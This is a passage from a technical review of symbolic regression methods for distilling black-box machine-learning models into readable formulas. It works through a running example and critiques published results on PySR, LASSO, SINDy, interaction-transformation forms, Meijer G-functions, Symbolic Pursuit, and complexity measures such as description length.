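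Chen and colleagues allowed sines everywhere, and one result was a 34-node formula for body fat that contains the term sin(738.74 Neck + sin(0.39 Weight)). The outer sine goes through a full cycle whenever the neck measurement changes by 0.0085 cm, far less than a tape measure can detect, so the term can't be sensibly interpreted as an effect of neck size. Yet for someone weighing 180 pounds, it moves the predicted body fat by up to 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Chen and colleagues still class the formula as interpretable because it has fewer than 40 nodes. A ban on nested sines would have excluded this term but not a simpler one with the same frequency, so an analyst who allows sines also needs to check the fitted constants.

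PySR lets the analyst cap the size of a denominator, count an exponential as three nodes instead of one, or forbid squaring an exponential. Aldeia and de França describe a more restrictive approach, the interaction-transformation form, which permits only a weighted sum of terms, each applying one function to a product of powers of the features. The running example fits this form exactly, with three terms. Evolution searches over the functions and powers, and ordinary least squares gives the weights directly, so the form avoids the redundant constants inside Operon's expanded trees. However, it excludes nested functions, even when the black box contains them.

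### Too many features

Adding features makes the search much harder. A tree with n leaves and only two-input operations has n − 1 operations. With b operators to choose from and d features plus a constant at each leaf, the number of such trees is

C(n−1) · b^(n−1) · (d + 1)^n,

where C(n−1) is the number of possible shapes (a Catalan number). For the seven-node expressions in the running example, n is 4 and there are five shapes. With addition and multiplication and three features, that makes 10,240 trees, even before choosing values for the constants. With 125 features it makes about ten billion. At eleven nodes the two figures are 5.5 million and about five quadrillion.

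Many of these trees are equivalent, and an evolutionary search doesn't try them all. But its mutations pick features at random, so the chance of picking the right one for a new leaf falls from one in three to one in 125. According to its documentation, PySR works best with few features. It can select the most important ones before the search, but this may discard a feature that matters only in combination with another.

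Chen and colleagues moved the selection into the search itself. Their program, DeepPySR, adds to PySR a mutation that replaces a feature with a constant. Its weight among the mutations at iteration t is

w(t) = w₀ · M · min(1, max(0, (t − T_start)/T_ramp)).

With w₀ = 1, M = 0.7, a start at iteration 50 and a ramp of 100 iterations, the weight is zero until iteration 50, reaches 0.35 at iteration 100 and stays at 0.7 from iteration 150. The search can therefore try every feature before it starts removing them. A pruned tree still has to win tournaments, so in principle a useful feature survives. However, pruning can remove features with small effects as well as those with none. In the running example, this mutation would turn x₁(2 + 3x₂) + 0.2x₃ into x₁(2 + 3x₂) plus a constant. The error would rise by only 0.013, which the size penalty could easily outweigh.

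The hardest test was to predict body mass index at seven ages between 8 and 27 from 125 features recorded in early childhood. In a comparison of convergence speed, plain PySR stalled at a mean squared error of about 19, while DeepPySR reached 1.4, a 13-fold improvement. The benefit was much smaller on held-out data. The average R² over the seven ages was 0.525 for DeepPySR and 0.370 for PySR. Squaring and averaging the published errors gives a mean squared error of about 9.4 for DeepPySR and 12.7 for PySR, a reduction of a quarter. PySR's error was lower on held-out data than in the convergence comparison, so the settings of that comparison apparently suited it badly.

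Even the held-out gap probably overstates the benefit of pruning. Chen and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among 27 combinations of search settings, without a separate test set, which tends to inflate the winning score. DeepPySR also has a new rule for picking one expression and can build formulas in layers, so some of the gap may come from those changes. With few features, pruning seems to matter little. On four physics equations with one to seven inputs, both programs recovered two exactly, and plain PySR was slightly more accurate on the others. The evidence supports pruning when there are many candidate features, but it doesn't support expecting a 13-fold gain.

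### Networks that propose formulas

A neural network can replace random mutation as the source of candidates. In Deep Symbolic Optimization, which Kunjir and colleagues ran alongside Operon, a recurrent network builds a tree one node at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every operator, feature or constant that could come next, and the program draws one. An optimiser then fits the constants, and the program calculates a reward of 1/(1 + e), where e is the expression's root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the target. In the running example, the reward is 0.60 for 2x₁ and 0.93 for x₁(2 + 3x₂). The program trains the network only on the best expressions in each batch because the goal is one excellent formula rather than a high average. It can also pass each batch to a genetic search to improve the expressions further.

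Kunjir and colleagues applied both programs to known mathematical functions, which is much like distillation because the outputs contain no noise. For the force needed to stretch a model polymer, Operon's formula was off by at most 0.05% and Deep Symbolic Optimization's by less than 0.15%, compared with about 17% for a standard textbook formula. For the logarithm of the factorial, both programs searched for a correction to a known approximation. Operon's correction had a much smaller error, but Deep Symbolic Optimization found the next two levels of the exact continued fraction. Someone trying to understand a black-box model might well prefer Deep Symbolic Optimization's answer, even though it is less accurate.

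Other networks skip the search at the time of use. A transformer trained on millions of made-up formulas and their data writes a formula directly from a new table. In *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression*, Otte, Franke and colleagues (2025) found that the share of test problems solved exactly rose from about 0.03 to 0.6 as they increased the training compute about a thousandfold. Their formulas had at most two variables and whole-number constants from −9 to 9, so the running example would be too hard. They also drew the test formulas from the same set of 100,000 structures as the training formulas, with new constants and data, so the result measures how well the transformer recognises familiar structures, which is easier than finding new ones.

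General-purpose language models can also propose formulas. A program gives the model the best formulas so far, prompts it for variations, fits their constants and returns their scores. The model's training on scientific text can steer it towards plausible equations, but this may be a disadvantage in distillation, because the black box may have learned something implausible.

### Benchmarks

The standard comparison of these programs is SRBench, first published in 2021. Aldeia and de França report that Operon ranked best overall in that comparison. Cranmer doubted that textbook equations with artificial data were a good guide to performance in science, and built a smaller benchmark, EmpiricalBench, from equations that scientists had originally discovered in data. In 2023 tests on EmpiricalBench, the purely neural methods recovered the fewest equations.

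A 2025 update by SRBench's maintainers covered nearly twice as many methods and found that no single algorithm dominated on all data sets, so it is hard to justify choosing a program by its rank alone. The benchmarks also don't quite measure what matters in distillation, because they score accuracy on labels or recovery of a known formula, and a trained network has no known formula to recover.

Exact recovery should also have a strict definition. Chen and colleagues require an R² within 10⁻⁸ of 1, but describe PySR's formula for gravitational force as exact at an R² of 0.998. The seven-node formula in the running example has an R² nearly as high, 0.994, even though it omits a feature.

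### Reading the result of a random search

Two runs of the same search on the same data can return different formulas. Cox and colleagues ran PySR 25 times before choosing their equations. For one of their data sets, the R² on held-out rows ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 across five runs, while that of neural networks stayed close to 0.97. The team threw out formulas that divided by zero within the range of the data, and when several of the rest were about equally good, they preferred those that had appeared in more runs.

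Some of their chosen formulas show how much an explanation can depend on such choices. These two give the same flow quantity, F₁, at beam energies of 250 and 400 MeV per nucleon:

F₁ = −0.173X² + 0.763X + 0.000394K − 0.218

F₁ = X(−0.204X + 0.000386K + 0.742) − 0.169

Both formulas have an R² of about 0.992. The effect of K doesn't depend on X in the 250 MeV formula, but K and X interact in the 400 MeV formula, where the effect of K is proportional to X. The two effects are almost equal at X = 1, the middle of the range of X. The physics may really differ between the two energies, or the two searches may have stopped at different but nearly equivalent forms. Fitting both structures to both data sets would help distinguish these explanations, and takes seconds once the structures are known.

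The chosen formula can also leave out a relevant feature. At their highest beam energy, Cox and colleagues chose the formula 2.8F₁ for X, although the search could also use a second flow quantity. The two quantities are strongly anticorrelated, so adding the second hardly improves the fit. Its absence from the formula is therefore not evidence that it is unrelated to X.

An unfinished search is harder to notice than an inconsistent one. PySR stops after a set number of iterations, at a time limit, when a formula meets a chosen target or when the user presses a key. None of these proves that no better formula exists. If the search on the running example stopped at x₁(2 + x₂), a reader would conclude that raising x₁ always raises the output, with a slope between 1 and 3. The formula has the right features and the right interaction, but the true slope runs from −1 to 5, so raising x₁ lowers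 the output over a sixth of the range of x₂.

In distillation the outputs have no noise, so all of the remaining error comes from the size limit, the operators or a search that stopped too early. The analyst can check the formula by subtracting it from the black box and running a new search on the difference. Here the difference is 2x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃, and the new search would quickly find its largest term.

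Restarting the search reduces the risk of missing the best formula through bad luck. If one run has a 30% chance of finding it, five runs all miss it 17% of the time and 25 runs almost never do. Repeated runs are practical for small problems. Cox and colleagues' searches took between one minute and half an hour on average, though Chen and colleagues needed 70 to 150 processor-hours per data set for all their settings. As with SLIME, the analyst should compare the runs by their outputs and partial effects, not by how the formulas look. If all the runs use the same operators, size limit and query table, their agreement doesn't show that those choices were right. For example, every run will miss a sine in the black box if the operator set doesn't include one.

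## Sparse sums of library terms and flexible functions

Two runs of an evolutionary search can return different formulas from the same table of queries. That randomness goes away if the analyst fixes the outer form of the formula in advance, as a weighted sum:

g(x) = b₀ + b₁φ₁(x) + b₂φ₂(x) + … + b_K φ_K(x)

The functions φ come from a list of candidate terms, called a library, and only the weights b are unknown. The formula is sparse if most of the weights are zero. Finding the weights is a linear regression, which is fast and gives the same answer every time. However, a term that isn't in the library can't appear in the formula, even if the black box's output depends heavily on it.

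### LASSO on the running example

For f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃, a simple library holds every term up to degree two: the three features, their squares and their pairwise products. Suppose the analyst samples the inputs evenly and standardises the nine columns to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ordinary least squares then gives weights of 1.155 for x₁, 1.0 for x₁x₂ and 0.115 for x₃. The other six weights are exactly zero because the outputs contain no noise and this black box is a sum of library terms. A real network would not be an exact sum of these terms, so least squares would give every term at least a little weight.

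LASSO is the standard way to clear out the small weights. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso*, proposed minimising the squared error while capping the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to make some weights exactly zero. In an equivalent form, LASSO minimises

½ MSE + λ(|b₁| + … + |b_K|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the columns are uncorrelated, as they are here, one can solve for each weight separately. If least squares gives a positive weight c, LASSO minimises ½(b − c)² + λ|b|. The slope of this expression for positive b is b − c + λ, so the minimum is at b = c − λ, or at zero if c is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.2, the results are:

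| Term | Least squares | LASSO | LASSO in original units | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.155 | 0.955 | 1.65 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ | 1.000 | 0.800 | 2.40 | 3 |
| x₃ | 0.115 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the other six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LASSO selects sensible terms but understates the effect of x₁ by 17% and the interaction by 20%. Refitting the two selected terms with ordinary least squares corrects this (last column) and raises the fidelity R² from 0.960 to 0.994. An analyst who wants to interpret the coefficients should always do this second fit.

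Changing λ produces different formulas. All three terms remain when λ is below 0.115, only x₁ and x₁x₂ remain between 0.115 and 1, and only x₁ remains between 1 and 1.155. Refitting these formulas gives the same three functions that appeared on the Pareto front, without any search over trees.

Standardising the columns affects how much LASSO shrinks each term. With the columns in their original units, the same λ of 0.2 would cut the weight of x₁ from 2 to 1.4 but that of x₁x₂ from 3 to 1.2. The product varies less than x₁, so it needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, and LASSO penalises larger coefficients more. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) recommends normalising the columns when the terms differ greatly in size.

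### Thresholding instead of shrinking

The best-known library method is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). Brunton and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015) to find the equations behind a system that changes over time, by regressing each variable's rate of change on a library of terms. Distillation uses the same regression, with the black box's outputs in place of the rates of change.

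SINDy usually finds its weights by repeated thresholding. It runs least squares on the whole library, deletes every term whose weight is below a chosen threshold, and refits the rest, repeating until no more terms are deleted. On the running example in original units, with a threshold of 0.5, the first fit gives weights of 2, 3 and 0.2. The program deletes x₃, refits, gets 2 and 3 again and stops. Thresholding doesn't shrink the remaining weights, so there is no shrinkage bias to correct. But a threshold of 2.5 would delete 2x₁ and keep the interaction, although 2x₁ accounts for more of the variation in the output. Standardising the columns would make that mistake less likely.

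Thresholding seems to find the right terms more often than LASSO. *AC-SINDy* (2026) reports this as a general observation, and *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) found that LASSO consistently failed to recover the exact set of terms in simulations, over a wide range of λ. Both papers concern dynamical systems, and the second deals with random ones, but LASSO can also fail on the noiseless outputs of a black box.

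Suppose a black box computes x₁ + x₂, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the library contains x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. On this range the product rises with both features. Its correlation with the output is 0.93, higher than the 0.71 of either feature alone, so as λ comes down from a high value, LASSO selects the product first. It then keeps the product at every smaller λ above zero. At λ = 0.02, with standardised columns, the formula is

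0.83x₁ + 0.83x₂ + 0.20x₁x₂ + a constant,

which contains an interaction that the black box doesn't have. The shrinkage is to blame. Reducing the weights of x₁ and x₂ leaves part of their sum unexplained, and the product makes up for this at a lower penalty than the features themselves.

Least squares on the same columns gives weights of 1, 1 and 0, so thresholding deletes the product immediately, and refitting after LASSO brings its weight to zero. Centring each feature at zero before multiplying also works, because the product is then uncorrelated with both features. Anyone who uses a library to look for interactions should centre the features first.

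Nearly identical terms cause a related problem. Between −1 and 1, x and sin x have a correlation of 0.999, so the data hardly distinguish them, yet a reader who sees a sine will expect an oscillation. *AutoSINDy* (2026) calls such near-duplicates the main cause of unstable coefficients in sparse regression. Its method goes through the candidates from simplest to most complex and accepts a term only if its correlation with every term already accepted is below a limit. This would keep x and reject sin x. However, the check only compares pairs, so it could accept x₁ + x₂, which has a correlation of 0.71 with each feature, alongside x₁ and x₂. The result also depends on the query distribution, since x and sin x are almost uncorrelated between 0 and 10.

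The analyst wants a good fit with as few terms as possible, and thresholding is a shortcut to that. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) notes that thresholding has convergence guarantees. *A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) lists several alternatives, including an exact search over sets of terms by integer programming. It also mentions repeating the selection on resampled rows, which takes little compute for a small library and would show the analyst which terms appear every time.

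### A network first, then LASSO

Kumar and Sumitra (2026), in *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, combine a library with a neural network. They apply eight functions (x, x², x³, sine, cosine, exponential, log(1 + x) and tanh) to every feature and multiply the results for every pair of features. They train a network on these columns to smooth out noise in the labels, then run LASSO to get a formula.

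The size of such a library limits how many features it can handle. With F functions and d features, it has

Fd + F² · d(d − 1)/2

terms, which is 216 for three features and 2,960 for ten. Kumar and Sumitra estimate that the cost of LASSO grows with the square of this number, so going from three features to ten makes that step about 190 times as expensive.

The pipeline was tested on standard problems with known formulas. On the first three, its root-mean-square error was between 0.009 and 0.012, against about 0.043 for SINDy and between 0.08 and 0.21 for PySR. On the fourth, PySR did best, with an error of 0.004 against the pipeline's 0.021.

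Those numbers don't show that the network helped find the formulas. In both the equation and the published code, LASSO fits the original labels, not the network's predictions, so the network has no influence on the formula's weights. SINDy also used the same library, so the lower errors may come from tuning λ or from scoring the network instead of the formula. The showcase result, a near-perfect recovery of x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, is also hard to explain because the listed library stops at x³ and only multiplies functions of different features.

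The basic idea is still sound, and fitting LASSO to the network's predictions easily repairs it. The formula then describes the network, and the analyst can add as many noiseless rows as they like.

### Terms that the search builds itself

Other methods keep the sum but build the terms as they go. *Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* presents one, Zoetrope Genetic Programming, which combines symbolic regression with sparse linear regression. The interaction-transformation form is stricter about what a term can look like. In *Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression* (2019), de Franca and Aldeia write it as

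g(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢ tᵢ(x₁^kᵢ₁ · x₂^kᵢ₂ · … · x_d^kᵢd).

The product of powers is the interaction, t is the transformation, and the exponents k are whole numbers. An example is 3.5 sin(x₁²x₂) + 5 log(x₂³/x₁). A program can store such a formula as a table of exponents, a list of functions and a list of weights. For the running example, the exponents are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every function is the identity, and the weights are 2, 3 and 0.2.

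With exponents from −3 to 3 and seven functions, there are about 2,400 possible terms for three features and two billion for ten, which is too many to list. De Franca and Aldeia's program, ITEA, instead evolves formulas with a limited number of terms. A mutation may add or drop a term, change an exponent, swap a function, or multiply or divide one term by another. Linear regression then refits all the weights.

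This makes interactions easy to find. Multiplying two terms adds their exponents, so a formula with the terms x₁ and x₂ is one mutation away from one with x₁ and x₁x₂, and the regression immediately gives the weights 2 and 3. In a search over trees, by contrast, a formula with the right structure can lose in tournament selection until its constants are tuned.

De Franca and Aldeia tested ITEA on ten data sets, fitting it to the labels rather than to a black box's predictions. On four of them, its average error was lower than that of random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. On the concrete strength data, its error was 6.33, compared with 5.25 for random forests, 10.44 for the best linear model and 13.65 for standard genetic programming. So the restricted form is flexible enough to fit a good deal of real data.

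A formula in this form can still be hard to read. Limited to five terms, ITEA returned this one for concrete strength, with an error of 6.74:

156.242 − 0.288 · water
− 0.003 √(water · fine · age)
− 11.762 log(coarse · fine² / (cement² · age))
+ 5.790 tanh(cement² · water · plasticiser² / (coarse² · age))
+ 0.000 (slag · water² · fine²)

"Fine" and "coarse" are the two kinds of aggregate, and "plasticiser" is short for superplasticiser. The logarithm includes four features but no interaction between them, because the log of a product is a sum of logs. The term equals 23.5 log(cement) + 11.8 log(age) − 23.5 log(fine) − 11.8 log(coarse).

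The tanh term works much like a switch, although it looks like the most complicated interaction. It adds nothing to the predicted strength of a mixture without superplasticiser, and 5.79 to that of mixtures like the two that de Franca and Aldeia analyse. For those two, the argument of tanh is about 24 and 5.9, so tanh is practically 1 for both.

Slag appears only in the last term, whose printed weight is rounded to zero. But in the first of the two mixtures, the product in brackets is about 2.3 trillion, so even a weight of 10⁻¹² would add 2.3 to the predicted strength. A reader therefore can't tell from the printed formula whether slag matters. Standardising the terms before printing their weights would have prevented this.

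The form's main limitation is that it cannot include a sum inside a function, so it can only approximate the Cox model's risk factor, exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

### Meijer G-functions

All the methods so far pick functions from a menu. Alaa and van der Schaar replaced the menu with one adjustable function, the Meijer G-function. Its general definition is an integral in the complex plane, but the simplest family shows the idea. It has a single parameter b, and equals

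x^b e^(−x).

At b = 0 this is e^(−x), and at b = 2 it is x²e^(−x). Since b can take any value in between, gradient descent can move smoothly from one function to the other, which it can't do with a fixed list of functions.

Larger families have more parameters. Four whole numbers (m, n, p, q) identify the family, with p parameters called a and q called b. Some special cases are:

| Family (m, n, p, q) | Parameters | Function |
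|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | b = 0 | e^(−x) |
| (0, 1, 3, 1) | a = 2, 2, 2; b = 1 | x |
| (1, 2, 2, 2) | a = 1, 1; b = 1, 0 | log(1 + x) |
| (1, 0, 0, 2), evaluated at x²/4 | b = 0, ½ | cos(x)/√π |

This flexibility has two drawbacks. First, gradient descent can't change the four whole numbers, so the analyst has to choose a family of functions before fitting, and e^(−x) and log(1 + x) belong to different families. Second, the function has no familiar name for most parameter values. Slightly changing the parameters for log(1 + x) generally gives a hypergeometric function, which few people can picture.

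### Symbolic metamodels

A G-function takes one input, so it needs some way to handle several features. Alaa and van der Schaar started from Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which states that sums and compositions of one-variable functions can express any continuous function of several variables. In practice they used a much simpler form, with one G-function for each feature and one for each product of two features:

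g(x) = Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢxⱼ)

For d features there are d(d + 1)/2 terms, so six for three features and 55 for ten. The algorithm samples inputs uniformly and adjusts all the parameters together by gradient descent. If the result falls outside the class of functions the analyst allows, the algorithm tries small random changes to the parameters and, as a last resort, substitutes a polynomial.

This works well with one feature. For e^(−3x), the algorithm returned x^0.000004 · e^(−2.99x), where the first factor remains because the fitted parameter b was close to zero but not exactly zero. An ordinary symbolic regression program found a quadratic with an R² of 0.970.

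With several features the formula is no longer sparse, since nothing in the method removes terms. The method also assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1, and rescaling can add terms of its own. If uᵢ = (xᵢ + 1)/2, the running example becomes

−2u₁ − 6u₂ + 12u₁u₂ + 0.4u₃ + 0.8.

The function is the same, but it now has a term in u₂ alone, and the coefficient of u₁ is negative. The number of terms in a sum and their signs can depend on where zero falls on each scale.

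Jana, Minacapelli and colleagues (2021), in *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models*, applied the method to three tree-based models of COVID-19 severity. The 20 features give 210 terms, and the paper prints only the beginning and end of each formula. The original models scored between 0.82 and 0.83 and the formulas between 0.75 and 0.79 on the ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

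Jana and colleagues attribute the gap to their small data set of 392 patients, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, since a black box can be queried without limit. The outputs of tree-based models also jump between values, and smooth functions approximate jumps poorly. Two blood measurements, bilirubin and D-dimer, had high weights in the formulas but were not among the original models' top features. Jana and colleagues present this as a discovery, but it could just as well mean that the formulas misdescribe the models.

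A test by Abroshan and colleagues suggests that fitting is as much of a problem as length. A single term can express sin(x₁x₂) exactly if its G-function belongs to the right family, but the method got an R² of −2.04 on this function. It probably did badly because, as Crabbe and colleagues note, it adjusts all the terms at once and uses the same family for every term. Trying five families for each of 55 terms would require 5⁵⁵ fits.

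### Symbolic Pursuit

Crabbe and colleagues avoided this by adding terms one at a time. Their method, Symbolic Pursuit, adapts a statistical technique from 1981 called projection pursuit. Its formula is a sum of ridge functions, each of which depends on a single weighted sum of the features:

g(x) = w₁g₁(v₁·x) + w₂g₂(v₂·x) + … + w_K g_K(v_K·x)

Here v·x stands for the sum of the features with weights v, and each g is a G-function. The exponential in the Cox model, which the interaction-transformation form can't express, is one ridge function. The algorithm works as follows:

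1. Fit one term to the black box's outputs. Try five families of G-functions and keep the best.
2. Subtract the formula so far from the black box and fit the next term to what is left.
3. Go back to each earlier term and refit it to whatever the other terms leave unexplained. This is called back-fitting.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining error is small enough.

Back-fitting helps because the first term must initially approximate the whole black box alone, and its best shape changes once other terms are added. Crabbe and colleagues proved that their five families cover powers, exponentials, sines, logarithms, simple fractions and several less familiar functions.

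Three of their ten test cases appeared earlier, in the comparison of fidelity and accuracy. All the black boxes used a software library's default settings. The full results, again averaged over five random splits, also show how many terms each formula had:

| Black box and data | Black box's own R² | Fidelity R² | Terms in the five splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, wine quality | 0.179 | 0.964 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
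| Network, yacht hydrodynamics | 0.426 | 0.978 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Network, Boston housing | 0.681 | 0.952 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Network, energy efficiency | 0.926 | 0.988 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Network, concrete strength | 0.538 | 0.988 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Support vector machine, wine quality | 0.331 | 0.904 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Support vector machine, yacht hydrodynamics | 0.555 | 0.973 | 3, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
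| Support vector machine, Boston housing | 0.740 | 0.984 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| Support vector machine, energy efficiency | 0.928 | 0.985 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Support vector machine, concrete strength | 0.676 | 0.971 | 3, 5, 3, 1, 5 |

Fidelity is above 0.95 in nine of the ten cases, and 48 of the 50 formulas have at most three terms. That is a big improvement on 55 terms, and it is good evidence that the method can describe a whole model of this kind briefly.

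The test would be more convincing with black boxes that were harder to describe. Fifteen of the 50 formulas have a single term, so they can vary along only one direction in the feature space. If such a formula closely matches a black box, the black box was already close to a function of one weighted sum. Some of the black boxes were also weak. The network's R² on concrete strength was 0.538, while the linear model in de Franca and Aldeia's test reaches roughly 0.6 on the same data. A comparison with a plain linear surrogate would have shown how much the G-functions contribute.

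Counting terms also understates how long these formulas are, because the method limits the number of terms but not the number of features in each. Every term gives a weight to every feature, so a five-term formula for the eight-feature concrete dataset has 40 feature weights, plus the parameters of five G-functions.

Many of the functions had no familiar closed form, including both functions in a two-term formula for wine quality. Crabbe and colleagues concede that some practitioners won't find such formulas interpretable, and suggest a LASSO penalty that pushes the parameters towards values where the G-function simplifies. They also point out that a reader can approximate each function with a polynomial near a given input, which is how they study feature weights and interactions in the wine model. Because each function has only one input, a reader can also plot it to see its shape without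 knowing its name.

### Can ridge functions express a product?

Abroshan and colleagues claim that Symbolic Pursuit can't represent even the simple function x₁x₂. But

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

and both squares are ridge functions of a kind that the method covers. The claim is therefore wrong, although the product does cost more than two terms. G-functions need inputs between 0 and 1, so Symbolic Pursuit replaces any negative weighted sum with zero. Since x₁ − x₂ is negative on half of the unit square, its square takes two terms, one for each sign, which makes three in total. Another version with three terms avoids negative sums altogether:

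x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²]

The same approach takes seven terms to express x₁x₂x₃, and a reader has to multiply out several brackets to see that they add up to a single product. This supports Abroshan and colleagues' point about readability.

### Simple functions with a price on every edge

Abroshan and colleagues' own method gives up G-functions for five simple ones with adjustable constants: a cubic polynomial, an exponential, a sine, a logarithm and a fraction. It arranges them in a tree with three layers. The features are at the bottom, a few middle nodes each add up functions of some of the features, and the top node adds up functions of the middle nodes:

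g(x) = Σ hᵢ(Σ gᵢⱼ(xⱼ))

Every edge of the tree carries one function. If the features are positive, a single middle node can produce x₁x₂ as exp(log x₁ + log x₂), with three edges. Genetic programming searches over the trees by swapping middle nodes, deleting edges and changing the type of function on an edge, while gradient descent tunes the constants. The score to minimise is

MSE + λE,

where E is the number of edges. Two middle nodes are enough for the running example:

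f = 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² + (2x₁ − 1.5x₁² − 1.5x₂² + 0.2x₃)

The second node only adds up functions of single features, so including x₃ there requires one extra edge. Deleting that edge raises the MSE by 0.013, so the penalized loss is lower without it whenever λ is above about 0.013. Unlike a penalty on the number of terms, this penalty also decreases when a term uses fewer features.

Abroshan and colleagues compared the methods on four functions of two features. The figures are R² values:

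| Function | Primitive functions | Symbolic Pursuit | Symbolic metamodel | Standard symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x₁ + x₂) | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.273 | 0.658 |
| sin(x₁x₂) | 0.962 | 0.978 | −2.04 | 0.988 |
| x₁x₂/(x₁² + x₂) | 0.895 | 0.878 | −5.46 | 0.256 |
| sinc(x₁² + x₂) | 0.952 | 0.937 | −0.26 | 0.886 |

Symbolic Pursuit beats the new method on sin(x₁x₂), which counts against the claim that it can't handle products. Its lower score on the exponential is more surprising, because exp(−3x₁ + x₂) is a single ridge function. Clipping at zero may explain the lower score, because it makes a single term constant wherever its input would be negative, and the weighted sum changes sign within the unit square.

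For that exponential, the new method returned

0.854 exp(−2.438 sin(1.371x₁ − 0.032) + 0.684x₂/(0.016x₂² + 0.204x₂ + 0.426)).

Abroshan and colleagues count this as finding the right functional form, because the outer function is an exponential. But the exponent should be −3x₁ + x₂, which the method could have written exactly with two of its polynomials. Between 0 and 1 the sine is close enough to a straight line to give a good score. The familiar functions make the formula easier to read, but it is still wrong outside that range. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, it gives 6.1, while the true value is about 0.0001.

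Neither method is clearly more faithful to models trained on real data. For the neural network trained on the yacht data, the new method's fidelity was 0.993 and Symbolic Pursuit's was 0.978. On the energy data, Symbolic Pursuit did better, with 0.996 against 0.970. The clearest difference is speed. One G-function takes one to four seconds to evaluate, and Symbolic Pursuit took 215 minutes to fit the yacht network, compared with 45 for the new method.

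Symbolic Pursuit also depends heavily on its random starting point. On an exponential of four features, its R² was −0.008 with the default seed and 0.649 with another, while the new method reached 0.979. Fitting a sum gives a repeatable answer only if the terms are fixed. If their shapes are adjustable, the analyst has to compare several runs, as with an evolutionary search.

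## How simplicity is measured and traded against accuracy

LASSO, thresholding and evolutionary search all trade some accuracy for a shorter formula. How much accuracy they lose depends on how length is measured, and *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed measure of interpretability, or even of accuracy.

### Counting nodes, operations and nesting

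The node count used so far gives every operator, constant and feature the same weight, although PySR's *Features and Options* explains how to give some of them more. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) defines several alternatives: the number of operations alone, the depth of the tree (the number of steps from the top node to the deepest leaf) and the sum of the subtree sizes. To calculate that sum, one counts each node together with all the nodes below it, then adds up the counts. A leaf deep inside a formula is counted many times, so nesting raises the complexity score sharply.

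These are the values for three expressions. The last column counts each sine as three nodes, the default that Tan and colleagues chose for SymTorch.

| Expression | Nodes | Operations | Depth | Sum of subtree sizes | Weighted nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁(2 + 3x₂) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 19 | 7 |
| 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ | 9 | 4 | 3 | 25 | 9 |
| sin(sin(sin(sin(x₁)))) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 13 |

The first two rows express the same function. If a search finds both, only the seven-node version stays on the Pareto front, because the longer one is no more accurate. Some readers would prefer the longer one, which gives the interaction its own term and coefficient. If the search finds only the longer version, PySR may never shorten it, because its automatic simplification has only a few rules.

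Few people could sketch the function in the third row, but it is the simplest of the three by node count and by the sum of subtree sizes, which is supposed to penalise nesting. It is the most complex only by depth and the weighted count.

Rewriting a formula can also change its number of terms and edges. The first row has one term and the second has two. In the three-layer trees of Abroshan and colleagues, the product x₁x₂ takes three edges when written as exp(log x₁ + log x₂) but six as ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂².

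A measure based on the shape of the function would avoid this problem. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* describes one from 2009, which uses the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates the expression, but few people have adopted it. This measure would rate the nested sines as simpler than their formula looks, because a cubic matches them to within about 0.02 between −1 and 1.

### Description length

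Any of these counts still has to be weighed against an error in different units. Description length puts both into the same unit, either bits or nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Imagine sending a table of outputs to someone who already has the inputs. It may be cheaper to send a formula first and then only the corrections to its predictions. The total length of the message is

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the formula and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections. The best formula is the one with the smallest total. *Priors for symbolic regression* (2023) credits Iba and colleagues with bringing this idea to genetic programming, and Udrescu and Tegmark with bringing it to symbolic regression.

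*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) gives a way to calculate the description length of a formula and the corrections needed to recover the data from it. A formula with k nodes, built from n different symbols, takes k ln n nats. Each constant θ stated to a precision of Δ adds about ln(|θ|/Δ). The corrections add minus the log of the likelihood, which grows with the squared error if the errors are Gaussian. The paper uses this measure instead of the standard information criteria of statistics because those count only the adjustable constants. They would give x₁ the same complexity penalty as a formula of four nested sines, since neither contains a constant.

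Description length can also distinguish between constants that each count as one node in an expression tree. Under the rules in *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020), the whole number 3 takes about 2 bits, while a fitted value of 2.9987 takes nearly 16 bits at a precision of 2⁻¹⁴.

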